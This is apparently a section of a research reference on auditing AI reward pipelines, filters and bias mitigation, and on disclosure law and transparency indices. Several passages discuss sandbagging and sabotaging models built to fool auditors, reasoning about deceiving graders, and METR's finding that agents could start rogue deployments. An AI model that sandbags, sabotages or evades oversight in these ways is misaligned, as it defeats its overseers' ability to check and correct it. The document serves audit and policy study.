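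In the second phase, the auditing team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. This time they classified two of the five correctly, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger. Retraining was more useful than that score suggests, because a single correct example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was sandbagging. One team and a handful of models are too few to establish a reliable success rate, and the researchers had built these models to fool auditors.

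Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding its behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the three models to conceal their sabotage.

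### When testing behavior is enough

Casper and colleagues call a claim that Google made in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, unsubstantiated. Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave the example of input/output auditing, which tests the system's behavior.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives a better argument for testing behavior. A black-box auditor examines the system itself, so the results reflect how it behaves in practice, and the method works whatever the system's components. Behavior is also what harms people. If a model marks down a job applicant for writing in African American English, the applicant is harmed whether the prejudice came from annotators or from pre-training. The paper doesn't claim that black-box access is always enough, and it leaves open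 when auditors need more.

Outside researchers can establish whether a failure occurs and how often, for the version and the kinds of prompts they test. A single example proves that a failure is possible. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool in which AI agents hold test conversations with a model, used 111 starting instructions to elicit deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight from a group of 14 frontier models. For some of these questions, testing the product gives better evidence than testing the weights alone. For example, a company choosing between two coding assistants wants to know how much insecure code reaches its programmers, which depends on the filters as well as the model.

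Black-box access can also be enough to compare versions and repeat published tests, if the developer keeps the old version running unchanged. Outsiders fail at these tasks mainly because developers change or withdraw their products, and access to the current version's internals would not let researchers test an earlier one.

When several explanations fit a model's behavior, outside researchers can't determine from that behavior alone which component was responsible, whether a filter had any effect, or whose preferences the model learned. Tests can reveal failures, but a finite number of them can't rule out failures on untested inputs.

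Casper and colleagues suggest how access to internals might help auditors predict a model's behavior on inputs they haven't tested. An auditor who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservatives or liberals can only collect examples from conversations. If the auditor trained a classifier on the model's internal activity and the classifier couldn't identify the user's side, that would be stronger evidence that the model won't pander this way. It wouldn't be conclusive, since a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

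The auditing games support some parts of Casper and colleagues' case better than others. Searching the training data was key in Anthropic's game, and retraining was the auditors' most effective method in the sandbagging game. Reading a model's internal activity gave mixed results. It was also key in Anthropic's game, but in AuditBench it helped with some models and made things worse with others. In the sandbagging game, it correctly pointed to one deceptive model but also raised false alarms.

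### Reconstructing the reward from a model's answers

If a developer keeps its reward pipeline secret, an outsider could try to infer the reward from the model's answers. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it starts with behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behavior.

The exact solution from the section on the reward pipeline shows what this requires. Rearranged, it gives the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

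$$R(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

As before, $\pi$ is the finished model, $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drift. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears when we compare two answers:

$$R(x,A) - R(x,B) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_0(A\mid x)}{\pi_0(B\mid x)}\right]$$

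Suppose the finished model gives answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If the starting model gave each answer half the time, A's reward is higher by $0.85\beta$. If the starting model already gave A 70% of the time, the two rewards are equal. If it gave A 90% of the time, B's reward is higher by $1.35\beta$. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell which answer had the higher reward.

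In all the experiments below, the researchers had the starting model. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two very small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text and then tried to recover the reward used in training. The recovered rewards separated toxic from harmless sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. They were slightly more accurate than the true reward, so they were good toxicity detectors but not exact copies of it.

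Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model as the method ran. Eight of them did similarly well, but some of those eight mostly penalized toxic text while others mostly rewarded harmless text. They see this variety as a strength because each version offers a plausible account of what people prefer. The variety is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know which reward the developer used.

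*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Llama 2 7B, and five known reward models. Its method learns a score that distinguishes the finished model's answer from several answers by the starting model. The recovered scores agreed with the true reward on 84% to 88% of pairs of answers and disagreed on the rest, roughly one pair in seven.

As a further check, Beigi and colleagues trained the starting model again with each recovered reward. GPT-4 compared the results with the original finished models and preferred the new ones 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. However, another method copied the original's behavior slightly better without producing a separate reward. A close copy of the behavior is therefore weak evidence that the recovered reward is the true one. Beigi and colleagues claim only to recover a reward that explains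 how training changed the model, not the exact reward.

Researchers also use the recovered reward to look for faults such as a preference for long answers. This requires about 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so an auditor must already have some idea of what it looks like. That seriously limits the method for finding faults outsiders don't already suspect, which is where they most need help.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address the ambiguity by estimating a range of plausible rewards instead of choosing one. The range should narrow as the auditor adds evidence. The auditor can also insert irrelevant keywords, which should make a sound estimate less certain but may make one that has learned a shortcut more certain. The auditor can then see when to distrust a reconstruction, but the method still requires answers from both the finished model and an earlier one.

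For Claude or GPT-6 Astra, only the developer has that earlier model. An outsider could substitute an open base model, but the calculation would attribute every difference between the two models to the reward, including differences in pre-training. The system prompt and the filters would add more errors unless the outsider could turn them off.

Even unlimited data would not remove all ambiguity about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows this formally for several common kinds of data. In the equations above, adding 10 points to every answer's reward changes nothing, as with a reward model's scores. A reward gap of 0.85 with $\beta = 1$ also has the same effect as a gap of 0.085 with $\beta = 0.1$, so researchers can't determine the size of the reward from answers alone.

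Outside researchers often don't need to identify the exact reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any of the plausible rewards will suffice if they all lead to the same outcome in the intended use. For example, any reward that fits the evidence may be enough for an auditor who wants to predict which of two answers the finished model will favor.

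An outsider who perfectly reconstructed the total reward still might not know what to repair in the pipeline. In the invented example based on the GPT-4o update, three different faults each gave the flattering answer the same lead. The reconstruction would recover that lead but not show which fault caused it.

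## What developers publish and what the law requires

A developer could answer, in a few paragraphs, many questions that outsiders can't answer by testing, such as which stages of training it used, who judged the model's answers, what instructions those people had, and how much each safeguard helped. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, has tracked how much large developers disclose.

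### How the Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index, published in December 2025. The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, of which 34 concern the data, labor and computing power used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

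The team contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on themselves. It wrote reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent that searched for information people had missed. Each report covers the company's flagship model as of May 2025, so the results are now more than a year old. Two team members scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised their scores by about ten points on average.

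IBM scored highest with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two figures are hard to compare. Stanford University (2025) asks readers to keep the "change in criteria in mind". The team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left nine unchanged and scored four companies for the first time. Fewer companies also wrote their own reports, in which they can disclose information they have never published. The seven that wrote reports averaged 54, while the other six averaged 25.

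Some of the decline in scores reflects a real drop in disclosure. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, and some withheld facts they had previously disclosed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data, its training stages and the objectives of those stages.

### The indicators that matter here

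The overall score includes many subjects unrelated to hidden safety components, such as water use and staff numbers. Eight of the indicators bear directly on the reward pipeline and on safeguards added in post-training:

| What the company had to disclose | Companies with the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The main sources of new data made by people | At most 9 |
| The instructions for making that data | At most 8 |
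| Every stage of training | About half |
| The objective of each stage | About half |
| A list of the mitigations added in post-training | 8 |
| The risk that each mitigation addresses | 5 |
| The measured effect of the mitigations | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating that measurement | 0 |

The limits in the first two rows follow from the published scores. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points for how they acquire data, and OpenAI earned only one point in that group, for naming its web crawler. Meta no longer disclosed its instructions. IBM earned both points, so neither count is zero.

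The "about half" figure comes from Wan and colleagues, who mention Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the same passage. Not all three disclosed their stages and objectives, however. OpenAI received zero for both. Anthropic can't have earned either point, because it earned at most three points for the resources behind its model, all for data acquisition.

In the last four rows, the number of companies falls as the required disclosure becomes easier for outsiders to check. Eight companies said which mitigations they had, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published a measured effect. No company reached the fourth of this reference's five disclosure levels, where outsiders can reproduce the measurement. The Index has no indicator for the fifth level, where outsiders can inspect the mitigation itself.

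The Index also largely omits vulnerability filters. The mitigation indicators in the table cover only post-training, while a filter like Copilot's acts on the finished model's output. Two other indicators cover safeguards in products and for outside programmers, but only against deliberate attacks, not accidental flaws in code. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, declined to take part. The Index barely covers prompt rewriters either. The closest indicator gives a point for publishing the default system prompt in at least one version of the product.

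### OpenAI's answers about o3

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" for the sources of its new human-made data, the instructions used to create that data, and the pay, location and protections of the people who produced it.

Asked about its training stages, OpenAI pointed to its system card and to a launch post that said it had used ten times more computing power in reinforcement learning. The scorers found "no substantive information" in this answer. They required little detail, and the sample answer they gave companies lists five stages in one sentence: pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF, specialized fine-tuning and final safety training. OpenAI could have written a similar sentence without revealing any reward weights or grader designs.

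OpenAI did better on mitigations. It listed three:

- training o3 to put system instructions ahead of those from developers and users
- training it not to identify people in pictures or draw unfounded conclusions about them
- training it to refuse dangerous requests about biology

OpenAI earned one point for linking these mitigations to risks and another for measuring their effect. The evidence for the second point was a set of biology and cybersecurity tests comparing o3 with a "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse. The scorers noted that these tests measured the combined effect of several layers of protection, not the separate effects of instruction training and refusal training. A reader therefore can't tell whether either kind of training had any effect, even though OpenAI received the point for "mitigations efficacy".

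The o3 system card reports that, in a simulation, a filter for dangerous biology missed four of the conversations it should have blocked, a recall of 98.7%. These figures imply about 308 test conversations, so the true miss rate for similar conversations could plausibly be between 0.4% and 3.3%. GitHub gives no comparable figure for its code filter that readers could question.

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra still leaves a gap on training. As the first section noted, it credits changes in grading without explaining them.

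### What IBM's 95 points do not prove

IBM earned all 34 points for the resources behind its model, but Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that some of these points don't match the information a reader might expect.

IBM has the point for annotator instructions, although it published none. It said it had acquired no new human-made data, so it had no instructions to publish. That answer is legitimate and useful, but IBM also generated training data with other models, including Mixtral from Mistral and Phi from Microsoft. It used this data in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly to make its own models harmless. The people whose judgments shaped Mixtral and Phi may therefore have influenced IBM's model too, and we can't learn from IBM's report who they were.

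IBM also earns the point for describing its data well enough for others to replicate it. To qualify, a company has to list its public and third-party datasets and say where to get them, but it doesn't have to release datasets it made itself. Some of IBM's own datasets are private, so an outsider with its complete list still couldn't assemble the same training data.

Published figures also sometimes come from an older version of a model. The Index names Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, but IBM's figures for computing power and risk come from Granite 3.0. The risk figures include a score of 0.85 for discrimination on the ATTAQ test, where higher is better. A buyer can't tell from that score how the model treats speakers of a particular dialect, or whether Granite 3.3 does better.

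These examples don't make IBM's score undeserved. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did, and we can find gaps in its answers only because it responded. The team disclosed that Stanford's research center has a partnership with IBM and says this did not affect the scoring. Readers can partly check this because the team published each company's answers with the reasons for its scores.

### Open weights with few explanations

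The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are probably the most influential, averaged 30.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed much more about how they built their models than about safety. Each earned three of the four points for basic information, such as size and architecture, and each gave the size of its training data. Of the five points for model mitigations, Alibaba and Meta earned none, and DeepSeek earned one for listing its mitigations. Anyone could download Llama 4 and measure its behavior, but Meta published no technical report explaining which parts of that behavior it intended.

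Transparency seems to depend more on who a company's customers are than on whether its model weights are open. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask for more transparency because they take on some of the model's risks. The sample is small, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

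### The rules at a glance

Several governments now require developers to disclose information whether or not their customers ask for it. The table shows where these rules apply to the components in this reference.

| Rule | What it covers | Who receives it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Training methods and objectives, checks for biased data; for the most powerful models, also alignment and software components | Regulators, on request | August 2, 2025 |
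| EU AI Act, training-data summary | Main kinds and sources of training data | The public | August 2, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Safeguards against catastrophic risks | The public, with redactions | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safeguards against severe risks | The public and a state office | January 1, 2027 |
| US procurement guidance on "unbiased" models | System cards, and sometimes training steps and bias tests | The agency buying the model | Agency policies due March 11, 2026 |

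### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a description of the reward. Its Annex XI lists what developers of *general-purpose* models, which can do a wide range of tasks, must include in their technical documentation. They must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The list also covers how the developer obtained and selected its data, and its methods for detecting biases in that data.

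Annex XI requires more documentation for models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Their developers must describe how they aligned and fine-tuned the model, and how its software components fit together. A developer that runs an output filter around the model would probably have to mention it. If another company buys access to the model and adds its own filter, as the maker of a coding assistant might, the model developer's documentation doesn't cover that filter.

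The wording leaves room for very short answers. The EU's *Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for the documentation. The form's example of a training description covers post-training in one sentence about learning from a dataset of human preferences to align the model with human values. OpenAI could have accurately used such a sentence for GPT-4o both before and after it added users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward in April 2025, and a regulator who read it would have had no reason to ask about flattery.

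Developers must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, or to national authorities if they request it. Those bodies must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Developers don't have to publish the documentation, though the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter set of facts, listed in Annex XII, that omits what the model is designed to optimize for. A hospital that buys a chatbot built on such a model therefore has no right under these provisions to learn what the model was rewarded for in training.

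Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk. This exemption makes sense for facts that anyone can read from the published weights or code, but less so for the reward pipeline, which neither reveals.

Besides reviewing documents, the AI Office may evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may demand access to the model, including its source code. A grader is often a program, so the power to demand source code might extend to graders, though the Act doesn't mention them.

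### The Code of Practice and the training-data summary

By the end of 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Index had signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI had signed part of it. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed, but the Act still applies to models they offer in the EU. The signatories averaged 11 points more than the others on the Index. Wan and colleagues don't attribute this gap to the Code, because the Code came out midway through their work.

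Signatories whose models pose systemic risk also send the AI Office a safety report on each of those models. The report must include the system prompt and explain how the developer intends the model to behave and which principles take priority. This would give regulators the behavior specification, which is different from the reward. The Code names four risks that every such report must address: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These do not include accidental flaws in suggested code or prejudice against a dialect.

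The training-data summary is the only document these rules require developers to publish for every general-purpose model, open or closed. It covers post-training as well as pre-training. A developer has to say, for example, whether it used data from its own customers or data generated by other models. It doesn't have to publish preference comparisons or the instructions given to annotators.

OpenAI's summaries suggest that the requirement has had some effect. In 2025, OpenAI declined to tell the Index team how much data it had used for o3. Its summary for GPT-6 Astra, mentioned in the first section, gives a figure of "more than 10 trillion" tokens, but that could mean 11 trillion or 90 trillion and might not be precise enough to earn a point. The summary describes filtering as generally as the o3 system card, which mentions "rigorous filtering" and for which the scorers gave no points on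 filtering.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. These include o3 and most of the other models in the 2025 Index, so their missing data summaries are not yet violations.

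### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, concerns *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations.

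These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons belongs in such a framework, but a filter for SQL injection probably doesn't, unless the developer thinks flawed code could cause a catastrophe. The law doesn't require developers to disclose how they reward their models or reduce bias.

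Developers must also report *critical safety incidents* to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. On a plain reading, neither of the reward faults described earlier would qualify. The GPT-4o update flattered users but didn't create a catastrophic risk of this kind. The graders that read models' reasoning may have weakened a safeguard, but that alone doesn't meet the definition.

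SB 53 is more useful for checking what developers choose to say. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a developer follows its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. If a company wrongly said its graders never saw a model's reasoning, the exemption would probably apply if it sincerely believed this, but might not if it knew the graders had seen the reasoning.

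Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing, and the unredacted version is preserved as evidence for a later investigation.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the act focuses on severe harm, so its disclosures are unlikely to reveal much about ordinary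 bias or insecure code.

### Federal purchases of "unbiased" models

The US government has addressed bias through its purchasing rules. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

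Because the order makes an exception for visible judgments, a developer can meet this part of the requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Under the order, officials should avoid demanding weights and other sensitive technical data where practicable.

In December 2025, the White House budget office explained how to apply the order. Agencies must obtain at least a developer's acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more when they need it, including what the developer did during training to influence the model's answers, and the methods and results of its bias tests. If a developer breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for the cost of removing the model.

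This guidance covers bias mitigation more directly than the state laws do. It could lead a developer to reveal that it rewards certain traits, as Anthropic does in its character training, or that it rewrites some prompts. But the information goes to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require the agency to publish it.

The order also treats ideological bias as the most important kind. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so a developer may hesitate to describe a method that makes generated pictures of firefighters more varied. A developer could also submit good results on a test of political even-handedness, such as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, without having measured whether its model is biased against speakers of certain dialects.

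## What disclosure would make assessment possible

Most of the documents the law now requires are too general to show which component caused a behavior, whether a safeguard had any effect, or whose judgments the model learned. Disclosing a few specific facts about each component would answer most of these questions and reveal far less than releasing the component itself.

### The minimum for rewards

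If a chatbot gives very cautious medical advice, the instructions to annotators would show whether the developer asked for caution. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, so at least one large developer has been willing to disclose them.

If the developer didn't ask for caution, the annotators may have preferred it themselves, and outsiders need to know whether they agreed with each other. Publishing every vote would put annotators' privacy at risk, but a single number can carry most of the *disagreement data*. Take the earlier example of 100 annotators who each judge ten similar pairs and together choose the A-type answer 70% of the time. Count how often each person chose it, then compare the variance of those counts with the variance that chance alone would produce:

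$$D = \frac{\text{observed variance}}{m\,p\,(1-p)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs per person and $p$ is the overall share choosing A, so the denominator is $10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 2.1$. If every annotator picks A at random 70% of the time, the observed variance is also about 2.1 and $D$ is about 1. If 70 people always choose A and 30 always choose B, the variance is 21 and $D$ is 10. A developer could publish $D$ for broad topics such as medicine or politics without revealing anyone's votes, if it had kept records linking votes to people.

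A list of graders should state what each grader scores, what text it receives and how much it influences the reward. The developer can measure influence by multiplying a grader's weight by the typical gap between its scores for two answers to the same prompt, then report each grader's share of the total. The weight alone doesn't show influence, because a grader whose scores hardly vary has little effect even with a large weight.

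In the invented example based on the GPT-4o update, three different faults gave the flattering answer the same lead. The honest answer scored 0.6 higher on the primary score, and the flattering answer scored 0.6 higher on users' ratings. With weights of 1 and 0.8, those gaps became 0.6 and 0.48, so the ratings had 44% of the total influence (0.48 out of 1.08). The flattering answer wins once that share passes 50%.

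| What happened | Ratings' share of influence | Entry in a log of changes |
|---|---|---|
| No fault yet | 44% | None |
| The developer gave ratings more weight | 55% | Ratings weight raised from 0.8 to 1.2 |
| The developer gave the primary score less weight | 57% | Primary weight lowered from 1 to 0.6 |
| Users began to rate answers differently | 55% | None |

The shares would have shown that ratings had gained influence, and a log of changes made during training would have shown what to repair. If the share jumps and the log has no entry to explain it, that suggests the cause is the ratings themselves.

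Neither the list nor the log would have revealed that some graders had access to models' reasoning, because Anthropic and OpenAI believed they didn't. Detecting the problem requires reading the text that the graders actually received. At the 1.5% rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an assessor who read 200 random samples would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one in which the grader received the model's reasoning.

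Reward models can inherit values from their base models, as the Llama and Gemma reward models did, and none of these items would reveal those values. Researchers would have to *query the reward model*, submitting pairs of answers and seeing which one it scores higher. For example, they could take 400 questions for which it scores the correct answer higher when the wording is neutral, add a user's mistaken opinion to each, and measure how often it then scores the answer matching that opinion higher. With 400 questions, the measured rate would be accurate to within about five percentage points.

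Competitors might copy a reward model by querying it. The developer can make that harder by returning only the preferred answer, without a score, and by capping the number of queries. A cap of 2,000 queries would give a competitor one eightieth as many comparisons as Anthropic released from its 2022 work.

### The minimum for code filters

Customers of Fernhill, the invented company with a vulnerability filter, first need a list of the flaws and programming languages the filter covers, so they know what to check themselves.

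They also need *error rates on a shared test set*. The catch rate of the simple filter built from Semgrep and Bandit depended almost entirely on the benchmark, so a developer that chooses its own test can largely determine its score. A shared set needs enough examples of each flaw to measure the catch rate precisely. Fernhill's filter caught 10 of the 50 flaws that weren't SQL injections, which is consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. With about 250 examples per flaw, the margin for a filter that catches 80% would narrow to five percentage points either way.

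Developers could train their filters on the test set if all of it were public, so an outside body should keep part of it secret. A filter that caught 95% of the public flaws and 70% of the secret ones would appear to have been tuned to the public part. Several experts would have to agree on the test set's labels.

*Results with the filter on and off* would have shown which of the two hypothetical coding assistants had the useful filter, even though both looked equally safe to users. A developer could safely let many researchers switch off a filter against accidental coding flaws, but should let only a few assessors switch off a filter against biological weapons.

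### The minimum for bias mitigation

If a developer says where a mitigation acts, testers can choose better prompts. They would test a prompt rewriter with historical scenes and a retrained model with subjects unlike those in the new training pictures.

The *rewritten prompt* takes almost no extra work to disclose because the software has already produced it. OpenAI and Google already return it in some cases. If OpenAI had shown it to everyone who requested a picture from DALL-E 2, users would not have needed a trick to explain the signs that the model drew.

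Developers should report results from both before and after bias mitigation. OpenAI claimed a twelvefold gain for DALL-E 2 without giving both figures. The results should also cover indirect cues to identity, such as dialect, because GPT-3.5 improved on explicit mentions of race but not on these cues.

The effect of a prompt rewriter can be tested by comparing outputs with the rewriter on and off. For post-training, the comparison is between saved copies of the model from before and after the relevant stage. Apertus's developers publish such copies, and a developer that keeps its model weights private could run the tests itself and let an assessor repeat them. The comparison would measure the combined effect of everything that changed during the stage. Isolating one bias-mitigation method would require repeating the stage without it, which may be too expensive for a large model.

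### Who should receive what

A developer can disclose information to three audiences. *The public* includes customers and journalists. *Vetted researchers* are outsiders whose identity and purpose someone has checked, and who can run experiments and publish the results. *Confidential assessors* work under contract, see the most, and publish their conclusions but not all of their evidence. The division of items among these audiences below is a judgment about each item's value and the harm it could do.

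| Component and item | Public | Vetted researchers | Confidential assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: annotator instructions | Full text, except passages that would help people evade refusals | Full text | All versions, with dates |
| Reward: disagreement | Broad description of annotators; $D$ by topic | Votes without names, on the developer's computers | Votes linked to individuals |
| Reward: graders and weights | What each grader scores, and its share of influence | Rubrics and weights | Code, and samples of the text each grader received |
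| Reward: changes in training | Short dated log | Log with the test results behind each change | Full log and saved copies of the model |
| Reward: the reward model | Results on standard bias tests | A capped number of queries | Unlimited queries and access to its internals |
| Filter: target flaws | Full list, with languages | Examples the developer used to define each flaw | Rules or weights |
| Filter: error rates | Misses and false alarms for each flaw and version | The public part of the test set, and the filter to run on it | The secret part, and samples from daily use |
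| Filter: on and off | Both insecure shares | A switch, if misuse is unlikely | A switch and the blocked suggestions |
| Bias: where it acts | Data, post-training, prompt or output | A description of the method | The data, code or instructions |
| Bias: rewritten prompt | Shown with each result | The rewriting instructions | Past versions of the instructions |
| Bias: before and after | Both figures, for direct and indirect cues | Test prompts, and a way to run both versions | Saved copies from before and after each stage |

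Most items in the public column reach the third of the five disclosure levels, where the developer reports a measured effect. Researchers could reproduce the measurements, and assessors could inspect the components. Even people who never check a published figure would then have more reason to trust it, because the developer would know that others could check it.

### Proposals for disclosing the reward

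Many of these items come from earlier proposals. In their 2023 paper on the limits of RLHF, Casper and colleagues said developers should disclose details of pre-training, how they chose and trained annotators, how they selected examples for feedback, what kind of feedback they collected, and how they checked its quality and consistency. For the reward model, they asked for the loss function, the treatment of disagreement, and test results that include deliberate attempts to make it fail. They also asked for tests of the finished model, audit reports, a list of expected failures, and plans to correct new ones.

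A developer could disclose most of this in little more than the time it takes to write it down. The main objection is that a vague sentence could satisfy almost any item, as the Transparency Index and the EU's documentation form have shown. The list also reflects a time when one reward model often did most of the scoring, and it has no entry for how several graders are weighted. OpenAI's account suggests those weights were central to the GPT-4o failure.

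Lambert, Gilbert and Zick called in the same year for researchers to have access to reward models. Researchers could then test the models instead of relying on a developer's description. A competitor could also use this access to grade its own model, which is the reason for a cap on queries. Access would reveal less about a pipeline like Rufus-Air, where a reward model scores only one of eight stages.

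A *Reward Report*, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a document in which a developer records what a system is optimizing for and why, and updates the record as that changes after release. If OpenAI had disclosed in such a report that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, outsiders would have had a reason to test for flattery in April 2025. Keeping the report up to date would be a burden, and outsiders would still have to trust the developer not to leave anything out.

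### Proposals for outside access

Charnock and colleagues divide what evaluators are given into model access, information about the model, and time. An evaluator who finds something odd needs time to design a new test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Some evaluators have had more than 20 business days.

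They combine the first two into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities of words | Substantial | A large jump in abilities |
| AL3 | Full internals, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

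Giving evaluators more access creates risks and extra work for the developer. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and one who works for several companies can accidentally pass know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think a dedicated liaison and standard terms would reduce the burden on the developer's staff. Software that lets evaluators analyze data without seeing it could also help, but they say it isn't yet efficient enough for very large computations. They designed the access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a release may depend on the result. A bias test may need quite different access, such as a rewriter's instructions but no model internals.

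Apollo Research wants to examine the training run as well as the finished model, because a model might write out reasoning about deceiving its graders halfway through training but no longer do so by the end. Inspections of training fall into three tiers.

In *checkpoint tests*, the assessor examines saved copies of the model from different points in training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send back the results, or let the assessor query the copies directly. Direct access is more useful because the assessor can follow up on unexpected results. The risk is that a competitor who obtained enough of the models' raw reasoning could train its own model on it. Limits on copying would reduce that risk.

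*Data inspections* cover the developer's training examples, tasks, graders and records of attempts. They can show whether the developer rewarded a bad habit, which checkpoint tests can't. They also reveal much more about how the developer trains its models. A developer could start with an old training run or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave differently. It could also run the assessor's search instructions itself and return only the scores, though the assessor would probably need some raw data to write good instructions.

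*Process reviews* examine what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. If a developer sees alarming reasoning and trains on more pleasant examples until the reasoning disappears, each step may look sensible, but together the steps resemble training the model to hide what it thinks. A log of these decisions is easier to share than the training data. But nobody yet knows how much such correction is too much, so an assessor would find it easier to describe the corrections than to judge whether they went too far.

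Assessors can test checkpoints and inspect data while training continues, so this work need not delay a release. Access is a harder problem, because developers hesitate to admit assessors who have no experience with such work, and assessors can't gain that experience without access.

### METR's pilot with four developers

For a broad assessment in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, the pace of progress, and how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents couldn't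 have made these deployments hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, unlike in some of METR's earlier work. METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and that METR would not then disclose that the company had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

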